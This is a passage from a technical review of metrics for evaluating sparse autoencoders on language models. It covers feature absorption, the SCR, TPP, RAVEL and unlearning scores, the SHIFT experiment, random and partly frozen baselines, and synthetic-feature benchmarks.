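For example, a batch might have 20 tokens with only the parent feature and 5 with both features. Without absorption, the parent latent has the value 1 on 25 tokens and the child latent has the value 1 on 5, so the sum in brackets is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24$. With full absorption and decoder directions of length 1, the parent latent has the value 1 on 20 tokens and the child latent has the value 1.41 on 5, so the sum rises to $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.63$. The L1 penalty instead falls from 30 to 27.1. The weight $\rho_{ij}^2$ further separates the two cases. It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 0.5 under full absorption, so only the absorbing dictionary is penalized.

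The bracketed sum alone doesn't rule out mild absorption. In this example, it is lowest when the child latent carries a third of the parent, and rises only beyond that point. Jin and colleagues derive a general condition for when more absorption increases the sum. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in trained SAEs.

The comparison of C2R with other designs used SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One of these designs, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how the latents fire. The figures below show the average over five training runs and the variation between runs. The KL score is the KL divergence on the same scale as loss recovered.

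| SAE | Absorption (lower is better) | Main latents per letter | KL score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

In Jin and colleagues' own figures for this test, Matryoshka SAEs have only about half as much absorption as C2R, although the paper states that C2R consistently does best. Elsewhere they make the narrower claim that C2R does best among methods that preserve reconstruction, which depends on how much weight one gives to a difference of about 0.003 in the KL score. The Matryoshka SAE's remaining divergence is about 8% higher than C2R's, which some users will gladly accept for half the absorption. C2R's lead over OrtSAE is smaller than the variation between runs. All three methods clearly improve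 on plain BatchTopK.

The number of main latents per letter barely differs between designs. It works out to between 27 and 28.5 latents for the 26 letters, so splitting as measured here is rare even in the SAE with the most absorption. A low split count is therefore not evidence that a dictionary's general latents are complete.

Lowering the absorption score can also make the rest of the dictionary worse. When Jin and colleagues removed the weight $\rho_{ij}^2$, or applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of the most similar ones, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction became much worse and the remaining latents overlapped more in direction. When they strengthened the normal penalty, absorption kept falling after reconstruction had started to get worse. A report of reduced absorption should therefore include reconstruction scores at the same L0 and width.

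## Measuring whether one concept can be removed or edited alone

If an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, a researcher should be able to delete what a model encodes about a person's gender and leave the profession intact. Absorption is one reason such edits fail. SAEBench's four disentanglement scores test these edits directly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) set latents to zero and measure the effect on linear probes. RAVEL copies latent values from one city or person to another, and the unlearning test sets latents to negative values.

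SCR and TPP need the most caution. Both support SAEBench's conclusion that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best, but Chanin found that both can fall as an SAE trains longer, even while its other scores improve.

### SHIFT, the experiment behind SCR

SCR grew out of an experiment with a biased classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could solve the task by detecting profession, gender or both. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

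Their method for removing the bias, SHIFT, needs no labelled biographies in which gender and profession are uncorrelated. The researchers found 67 latents, from SAEs at many places in the model, that influenced the classifier's answers. For each one, they read the passages on which it fired most strongly and looked at which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, for example because a latent promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

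The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. The last column is profession accuracy in the worst-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training on the biased set | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
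| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After SHIFT, its answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. Ablating individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used gender labels to choose them, so the SAE latents were better units for this edit. Choosing latents by hand worked as well on average as choosing them with gender labels, and much better for the worst-performing group.

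SHIFT can also test the dictionary, since a better dictionary should allow a cleaner edit. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses SHIFT to compare a general SAE with a specialised one, and reports that the specialised SAE raised profession accuracy by 1.7%.

### How SCR works

A test that requires a person to read dozens of latents for every SAE is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore automated it. In the version that SAEBench adopted, the evaluation works as follows:

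1. Choose two classes, such as professors and nurses, and an attribute that should not matter, such as gender. Build a biased training set and a balanced test set.
2. Train a linear classifier on the biased set.
3. Train a second probe to detect the unwanted attribute, and use it to rank the SAE's latents.
4. Set the top $N$ latents to zero.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set.

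The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If the classifier's accuracy at predicting professions rises from 0.60 to 0.75 after the ablation, and the probe's is 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43. By the same formula, SHIFT scored 0.86 in the original experiment and the neurons scored 0.44.

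SCR can be negative. In the example, if the ablated latents also carry information about profession, accuracy might fall to 0.55, for a score of −0.14. A low score can therefore result either from gender information surviving in other latents or from the ablation damaging the information about profession. The evaluator can distinguish between these causes by also measuring how often the classifier's answers match gender after the ablation, as Marks and colleagues did.

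The score also depends on its denominator, the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. One percentage point of accuracy (10 texts in SAEBench's test set of 1,000) changes the score by 0.03 when the gap is 0.35 and by 0.10 when the gap is 0.10. Karvonen and colleagues kept only class pairs for which the biased classifier reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 on both attributes, so that there was a mixture of signals to separate.

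SAEBench averages SCR over eight class pairs. It draws the classes for TPP from the same two datasets.

| Dataset | Unwanted attribute in SCR | Class pairs for SCR | Classes for TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher | Accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker |
| Amazon Reviews | Sentiment | Pet supplies / office products; books / music on CD and vinyl; electronics / software; toys and games / industrial and scientific goods | Electronics, musical instruments, mobile phones and accessories, toys and games, industrial and scientific goods |

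### Details that change the SCR score

The evaluator can remove gender to improve the detection of profession, as the score's name suggests, or remove profession to improve the detection of gender. The biased classifier gives a single yes-or-no answer, so it can't match both labels on the whole balanced set. One answer can be right about both labels for male professors and female nurses, but for female professors and male nurses, who make up the other half of the set, every answer is right about one label and wrong about the other. The average of the two accuracies is therefore at most 0.75, and on that second half the classifier can gain accuracy on one label only by losing it on the other.

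The attribute a classifier mostly relies on depends on the language model. In the 2024 experiments, classifiers trained on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those trained on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues therefore removed profession and measured gender. With the best SAE, gender accuracy on the professor and nurse pair rose from 0.64 to 0.83, and profession accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.65. Removing profession tests the separation of concepts just as well, but it doesn't show gender bias being removed, so a report should state which attribute the evaluator removed.

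Training settings also affect the mixture. When the researchers used a large batch size on Gemma-2-2B, the classifier's answers matched gender less than 55% of the time, so there was hardly any mixture to separate. Smaller batches gave a more balanced classifier. SAEBench uses a batch size of 16 and an L1 penalty of 0.001 on the probe, and Chanin notes that both settings affect the score.

There are also two accounts of how the evaluator ranks the latents. The 2024 paper and SAEBench describe probe attribution. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$, and a probe with weights $w$, the attribution is

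$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)(\bar{h}_i^{+} - \bar{h}_i^{-})$$

where $\bar{h}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{h}_i^{-}$ are the latent's average values on texts with and without the attribute. The first factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output, and the second is how differently the latent behaves on the two groups. Chanin's description of SCR mentions only the second factor, the difference in average values.

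The two rules can choose different latents. Suppose latent A averages 3.0 on women's biographies and 1.0 on men's, but its direction hardly overlaps with the probe's ($d_A \cdot w = 0.1$). Latent B averages 0.8 and 0.2, with $d_B \cdot w = 0.5$. The difference in averages is 2.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so the simpler rule ranks A first. Probe attribution multiplies each difference by the overlap, which gives 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so it ranks B first. Ablating B reduces the gap in the probe's output between women's and men's biographies more than ablating A does.

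The standard number of ablated latents, $N$, also varies. Karvonen and colleagues used $N$ = 20 for the main results in SAEBench because a person can still inspect 20 latents by hand. Chanin calls $N$ = 10 the standard setting, and the 2024 paper used up to 50 on Gemma-2-2B. The choice has a large effect on the score. In Chanin's audit, a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents had an SCR score of 0.17 at $N$ = 10, 0.26 at $N$ = 20 and 0.35 at $N$ = 50. According to the package page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, every evaluation has a configuration file with its recommended settings. Anyone who reports SCR should give $N$ and the selection rule from the version they ran.

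SCR, the automated version of SHIFT, also loses part of the original's appeal because it uses gender labels to choose which latents to remove. Marks and colleagues removed gender without those labels. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues tried to stay closer to the original by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether each latent was related to the concept. Claude was given five passages on which the latent fired and five tokens that the latent promoted. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench omits the judge to save money and avoid its biases.

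That is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who has gender labels can also use an ordinary concept-erasure method such as LEACE, which computes a linear edit that removes a labelled concept from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues say that they were not trying to improve on such methods, and acknowledge in SAEBench that baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. A high SCR score is therefore not a reason to prefer an SAE for removing a known bias.

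### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR only works with datasets in which two attributes can be made to coincide. TPP needs just one set of classes, such as professions, so it can use many more datasets. The evaluator trains a separate yes-or-no probe for each class and finds the $N$ latents that contribute most to that probe. TPP includes only latents that push towards the class, whereas SCR also includes those that push strongly against it. The evaluator then ablates one class's latents at a time and measures the accuracy of every probe after each ablation.

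An invented example with three professions shows how the score works. Each entry is a drop in accuracy, so 0.30 could mean a fall from 0.95 to 0.65.

| Ablated latents | Drop for accountant probe | Drop for attorney probe | Drop for dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Attorney | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The diagonal contains the intended damage, which averages 0.30. The other six entries are side effects and average 0.03. TPP is the difference, 0.27. In symbols, let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the evaluator has ablated the latents of class $i$. With higher scores being better, the formula is

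$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula printed in the SAEBench paper reverses the subtraction, giving $A_{i,j} - A_j$. That version would give the SAE in the example a score of −0.27, and better SAEs would score lower. The paper's text and plots treat higher TPP as better, so published results should be read with the formula above.

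As with SCR, a low TPP score can mean either that the ablation removed little or that it also damaged other classes. If every drop on the diagonal is 0.02 and all the others are 0, the score is 0.02, and the SAE has isolated what it removes but hasn't removed much. If the diagonal drops average 0.30 and the others average 0.28, the score is also 0.02, but the ablation has damaged every class. The full table of drops distinguishes these cases.

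TPP scores are small at low $N$. The Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.025 at $N$ = 10, so ablating 10 latents reduced the intended probe's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points more than the other probes' accuracy. The score rose to 0.345 at $N$ = 500, but few people would want to inspect 500 latents to understand one profession.

### Why the tests set latents to zero

Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation because it is stricter than steering, which pushes latents far above or below their normal values. Suppose an SAE spreads gender over five latents. On a woman's biography, each adds 2 to a probe's output, for a total of 10, and the probe answers "woman" if the total is above 1. Zeroing one latent leaves 8 and zeroing four leaves 2, so the answer doesn't change until the evaluator zeroes all five. With steering, the evaluator could push a single latent's contribution from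 2 to −8, which would bring the total to 0 and change the answer, although the other four latents still encode gender.

An SAE that scores well when only a small number $N$ of latents are zero-ablated should have each concept's latents in one small group. Karvonen and colleagues call this completeness. Their second requirement, isolation, is that different concepts have different groups. A good score at large $N$ is weaker evidence of such grouping, because ablating hundreds of latents can remove even a scattered concept. This reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the score rises with the quality of the dictionary, which has to be checked separately.

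### Both scores can fall during training

A score can be checked by evaluating the same SAE at several points in its training. Training improves reconstruction and should also improve the dictionary, at least on average, so a reliable score should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two used the BatchTopK design and two used the Matryoshka design, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens, evaluated it at 28 points during training, and fitted a straight line to each score, leaving out the first 100 million tokens.

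The table gives the slopes for three of the SAEs, in score units per billion tokens. A negative slope means the score fell as training continued.

| SAE | Score | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | TPP | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | TPP | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
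| Matryoshka, k = 50 | TPP | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | SCR | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | SCR | −0.030 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | SCR | +0.022 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.046 | −0.066 |

TPP improved for all four SAEs at $N$ = 10 and below, and declined for all four at $N$ = 50 and above. SCR declined at $N$ = 10 and above for both BatchTopK SAEs, and at $N$ = 50 and above for the Matryoshka SAEs. These changes are large relative to the scores. A slope of −0.065 per billion tokens lowers a score by about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, and the two Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit scored only 0.17 and 0.29 at $N$ = 10. Over the same period, reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the average RAVEL score all improved.

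This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of check and found that both scores rose on average. Much of the disagreement may come from the part of training that each check covers. The SAEs in the 2024 paper trained on only 200 million tokens, and they had already reached 85% of their final SCR score after 20 million. A score that climbs steeply at first and then slowly declines would pass that check and fail Chanin's. (The 2024 paper also used a different layer, and an $N$ of up to 50.)

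In the early check, a ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP without the language model judge. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to its extremely dense code, which had an L0 of about 9,000. Both scores also depend on sparsity in trained SAEs, so differences in L0 confound comparisons between SAEs.

Chanin's analysis shows that an SAE can score worse at $N$ = 500 after more training, which counts against the metric. He also writes that this decline would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one, but his analysis doesn't quite show that, because he left out the snapshots with random weights.

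With longer training, TPP rose at $N$ = 10 but fell at $N$ = 50 and above, so two reasonable settings led to opposite conclusions about the same SAEs. The decline in scores could be real if longer training creates more specific latents, which would scatter each concept more widely and make it harder to remove. The SCR results on BatchTopK SAEs would fit this explanation, but the TPP results do not, because scattering should do the most harm at small $N$, when the evaluator can ablate only a few latents. In synthetic tests with known features, SCR at $N$ = 50 and above also tended to be higher for the worse dictionaries.

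The decline also affects comparisons between designs. At $N$ = 10, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK SAE with $k$ = 50 and rose by 0.005 for the corresponding Matryoshka SAE, so the difference between them shifts by about 0.07 in the Matryoshka SAE's favour with each additional billion tokens. A comparison after 500 million tokens, the length of training in SAEBench, would therefore give a different gap from one after 1.5 billion.

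Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, and his evidence justifies this. An improvement in these scores alone shouldn't count as evidence for a new design. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is also narrower without them, although RAVEL and the absorption results still support it.

The original kind of experiment is still useful for someone who wants to remove a particular concept, because accuracy on balanced data is then the result they care about, not a proxy for the quality of the whole dictionary. The evaluator should report accuracy for both attributes and for the worst group, and compare the SAE with an ordinary concept-erasure method.

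### RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models; Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a researcher can change one fact about an entity and leave its other facts alone. Unlike SCR and TPP, it measures the language model's own output after the edit. In a typical edit, the model's answer for which country Paris is in should change to Japan, but its answer for the language people speak there should remain French.

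SAEBench uses cities, whose attributes are country, continent and language, and Nobel Prize winners, whose attributes are country of birth, field and gender. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model answers most accurately, because editing a fact the model hasn't learned would reveal nothing.

To move Paris to Japan, the evaluator encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris. If a name has several tokens, the edit applies only to the last. A binary mask $m$ determines which latents to copy:

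$$h_i' = m_i\, h_i^{\mathrm{Tokyo}} + (1 - m_i)\, h_i^{\mathrm{Paris}}$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 if the evaluator copies latent $i$ and 0 if not. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the mask starts with values between 0 and 1, which ordinary training can adjust and gradually push to 0 or 1. The evaluator uses 7,000 examples, half to train the mask to change the intended attribute and half to train it to preserve the others. The evaluator then decodes the edited latents with the SAE, replaces the original activation with the result, and has the model complete the prompt.

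Three numbers come out of this. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes to the new value, and the isolation score how often the other attributes stay the same. Their average is the disentanglement score. For the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, an average of 0.706. (His appendix swaps the names of the isolation and disentanglement scores in one description, but his tables confirm that disentanglement is the average.)

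An average of 0.706 is less impressive than it sounds, because copying none of the latents or all of them already gives about 0.5. Copying none changes nothing, so the cause score is about 0 and the isolation score is close to 1 if the reconstruction is good. Copying all of them turns Paris into Tokyo, so the cause score is close to 1 but isolation is close to 0 wherever the two cities differ. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 with a stronger method that also learns its own directions for the edit. The Gemma Scope SAE's score is a little more than halfway between 0.5 and 0.87.

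Chanin recommends reporting the average but not the separate cause and isolation scores. In his experiments, the separate scores barely changed during training, while the average rose. They also trade off against each other, because a mask that copies more latents changes the intended attribute more often but disturbs the others more. Two training runs can therefore balance cause and isolation differently without a real difference in quality, while the average is much steadier.

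SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues leave it out of RAVEL because adding it back often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. The lower score makes sense because the error comes from the original activation and may still contain information about the original entity, such as Paris. Leaving the error out also means that an SAE with poor reconstruction can score lower even if its latents separate the attributes well.

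RAVEL's mask can select any number of latents, so an SAE that spreads "country" over 200 latents could still do well if none of them carries language. A good RAVEL score is therefore evidence that attributes can be separated with the help of thousands of labelled examples, but not that a person could find and understand the latents involved. The six attributes also cover only a small part of a model's knowledge, and some of them are closely tied. If a model computes the continent from the country, an edit that moves Paris to Japan but keeps it in Europe may be hard for any method.

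RAVEL is also harder to run than the other tests. Its datasets and prompts in SAEBench are specific to Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin left it out for SAEs on GPT-2 and Llama. He also found it crashes with version 5.6.2 of the transformers library unless the user patches the code. The package page recommends using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because changing the batch size can slightly alter the results of steps such as training a binary mask.

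### The unlearning score

The unlearning test, adapted from a method by Farrell and colleagues, measures whether an evaluator can suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its other knowledge. The evaluator selects latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and forces them to a large negative value whenever they activate. The evaluator tries 16 combinations of settings (two limits on how often a latent may fire on Wikipedia, 10 or 20 latents, and four strengths). The score comes from the combination with the lowest accuracy on biology questions, among those that keep accuracy above 99% on unrelated questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. The test counts only questions that the original model answers correctly in every order of the options. The score has a narrow basis, because Karvonen and colleagues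 found that Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. Gemma Scope SAEs from the latest layers they tested scored near zero at every width. Chanin did not audit the score, because it requires chat models and the other scores use base models. Because the test uses steering, a good result shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but not that the latents contained all of its knowledge of hazardous biology.

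### Steering and the choice of latents

None of these four scores compares SAEs with the simplest ways of changing a model's behaviour, but AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations so that its text moves towards a concept. With an SAE, the direction is usually a latent's decoder direction. According to Chanin's summary of the findings, SAE steering did worse than prompting, where the user asks the model for what they want. It also did worse than steering with a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

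As in the comparison between SAE probes and ordinary probes, a method that uses labelled examples directly is hard to outperform when the researcher already knows the concept and has those examples. Chanin left AxBench out of his audit because it is a general test of steering and isn't specific to SAEs, but that generality is an advantage for a user choosing a method.

A poor steering result is weaker evidence about the dictionary, because it also depends on which latent the evaluator chose. People usually choose a latent from a description of the passages on which it fires, but steering depends on how its decoder direction affects later layers. Suppose one latent fires on every mention of France but has little effect on the model's next words, while another fires less reliably but strongly promotes French vocabulary. Someone who wants the model to write about France would choose the first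 from its description, even though the second may steer better. Inaccurate descriptions can make the choice worse.

A fairer test of the dictionary would try several candidate latents on one set of prompts, keep the one that steers best, and measure it on new prompts. The baselines should have the same labelled examples. If the SAE still loses, a poor choice of latent is a much less likely explanation.

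## Testing the scores on random controls and known features

A score can be precise and repeatable without measuring the quality of a dictionary. One way to check is to run it on a deliberately broken dictionary, which should lower the score. Another is to plant known features in artificial activations, train SAEs on those activations, and see whether the SAEs that found the features score better.

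### Shuffled and random dictionaries

In his audit, Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125 and made two broken copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent still fires on the same tokens but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. A latent for French text might now add the direction for basketball. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random numbers and set one common threshold to give the same L0.

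The table shows the average of three runs. Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than SAEBench normally does, so the figures can be compared with each other but not with those from full runs.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
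| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change probing or automated interpretability scores, because both use only the latents' values, which the encoder produces. That is fine for detecting concepts, but steering and ablation depend on the decoder directions, and a high probing score is no evidence that those are right.

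RAVEL, SCR and TPP depend on the decoder. RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so a shuffled decoder garbles the activation before the evaluator edits anything. The fall in its score therefore shows that RAVEL requires a working decoder, but not that it measures how well the latents separate attributes. TPP's fall is less certain than the others because the original SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs.

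The random SAE gives the floor for each score. It does surprisingly well on probing because the evaluator chooses the best of 16,384 latents. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with a concept's direction, but the best of the 16,384 reaches about 0.08, and the probe can combine five of the best latents.

An evaluator should therefore compare a probing score with this floor rather than with the 0.5 of random guessing. Under these settings, an SAE that scores 0.80 is only halfway between random weights and the original's 0.858. The floor for automated interpretability is 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge can get by always answering "doesn't fire". These floors will change with $k$, the datasets and the width, so an evaluator should measure them again for each comparison. Both broken copies take little compute to make because neither needs training.

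### SAEs with half their weights frozen

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test. They fixed part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual. If a score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, they argue, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these partly random ones. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** The decoder directions stay random, and only the encoder trains.
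- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** The decoder directions start out random. Training can move each one, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen Encoder:** The encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts the firing threshold and the decoder.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

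| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On the paper's version of automated interpretability, where chance is 0.5, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With the Frozen Encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

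Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The results support a weaker claim, because this comparison takes the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The Frozen Decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on probing, but its RAVEL score is not far above the 0.5 that an evaluator can get by copying all of the latents or none. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE on RAVEL, but its probing score at $k$ = 1 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from single entries of the residual stream.

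The significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, across two SAE designs and three layers from two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for RAVEL. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the other comparisons don't show that the scores are equal. Some ties are also uninformative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on RAVEL and the baselines 0.491 to 0.509, so none did noticeably better than copying everything or nothing.

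The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If a latent starts at a random direction $r$ and a feature $f$ is perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to $0.8r + 0.6f$. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, about 30 times the typical overlap between two random directions. A latent can therefore learn a large part of a feature without reaching it, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range.

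They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the overlap with such a feature at 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. The small drop in RAVEL is the best evidence for their argument, since a decoder this close to random still reached most of the trained SAE's score.

These baselines beat Chanin's random SAE on RAVEL because they are partly trained, whereas Chanin tuned only a threshold. The Frozen Encoder scored 0.641 and the random SAE 0.291, since a trained decoder can turn even random firing patterns back into a usable activation. Probing ignores the decoder, so the two score almost the same there at $k$ = 5 (0.731 and 0.744). The Frozen Decoder does better on probing than either because its encoder is trained.

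Chanin's control therefore measures the score an SAE gets without any learning, while the frozen baselines measure how much of the score an SAE can reach when only part of it learns freely. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them on each score. This check is useful but takes a lot of compute, as each of their training runs took about 12 hours on an A100 graphics card.

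### SAEs for untrained language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model rather than the SAE. In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that SAEs find features even in models that have learned no structure.

An untrained model still computes different activations for different tokens, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and a judge can describe that latent correctly. The pattern comes from the text, not from anything the model has learned. A high interpretability score therefore shows that people can describe when the latents fire, but the latents may not tell them anything about what the model learned in training. An evaluator can test for this by training an SAE the same way on an untrained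 copy of the model and comparing the scores.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Random controls can show that a score is too lenient, but testing whether it ranks reasonable dictionaries correctly requires knowing the true features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

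In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a decoder direction in the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Dictionaries that explain the same share of the variance can therefore differ widely in how many features they recover.

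The test probably crowds features together more than a real language model does. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the 19 other active features disturb the measurement of any one feature by about $\sqrt{19} \times 0.1 = 0.44$ of its strength. With 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives 0.21. But TopK's near-perfect result in the simpler version of the test shows that the features were recoverable, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs missed them.

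The frozen baselines stayed competitive with TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but this doesn't show that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues think it does, but their comparison relies on the same scores that they consider unable to detect whether an SAE has found the true features, so it can't show how many the TopK SAE found on Gemma.

### SynthSAEBench

The features in this test were independent of each other, unlike those of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 feature directions $f_i$ in 768 dimensions, and each activation is

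$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i f_i + b$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero. On average, 34 features are active at once. The test imitates several properties that a language model's features are thought to have:

- **Superposition:** A feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to reach the same level.
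- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and there are three levels below the top. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one of the four children is active at a time.
- **Correlation:** Some features tend to appear together even when neither is the other's parent.
- **Unequal frequency:** The most common feature has a base firing rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.

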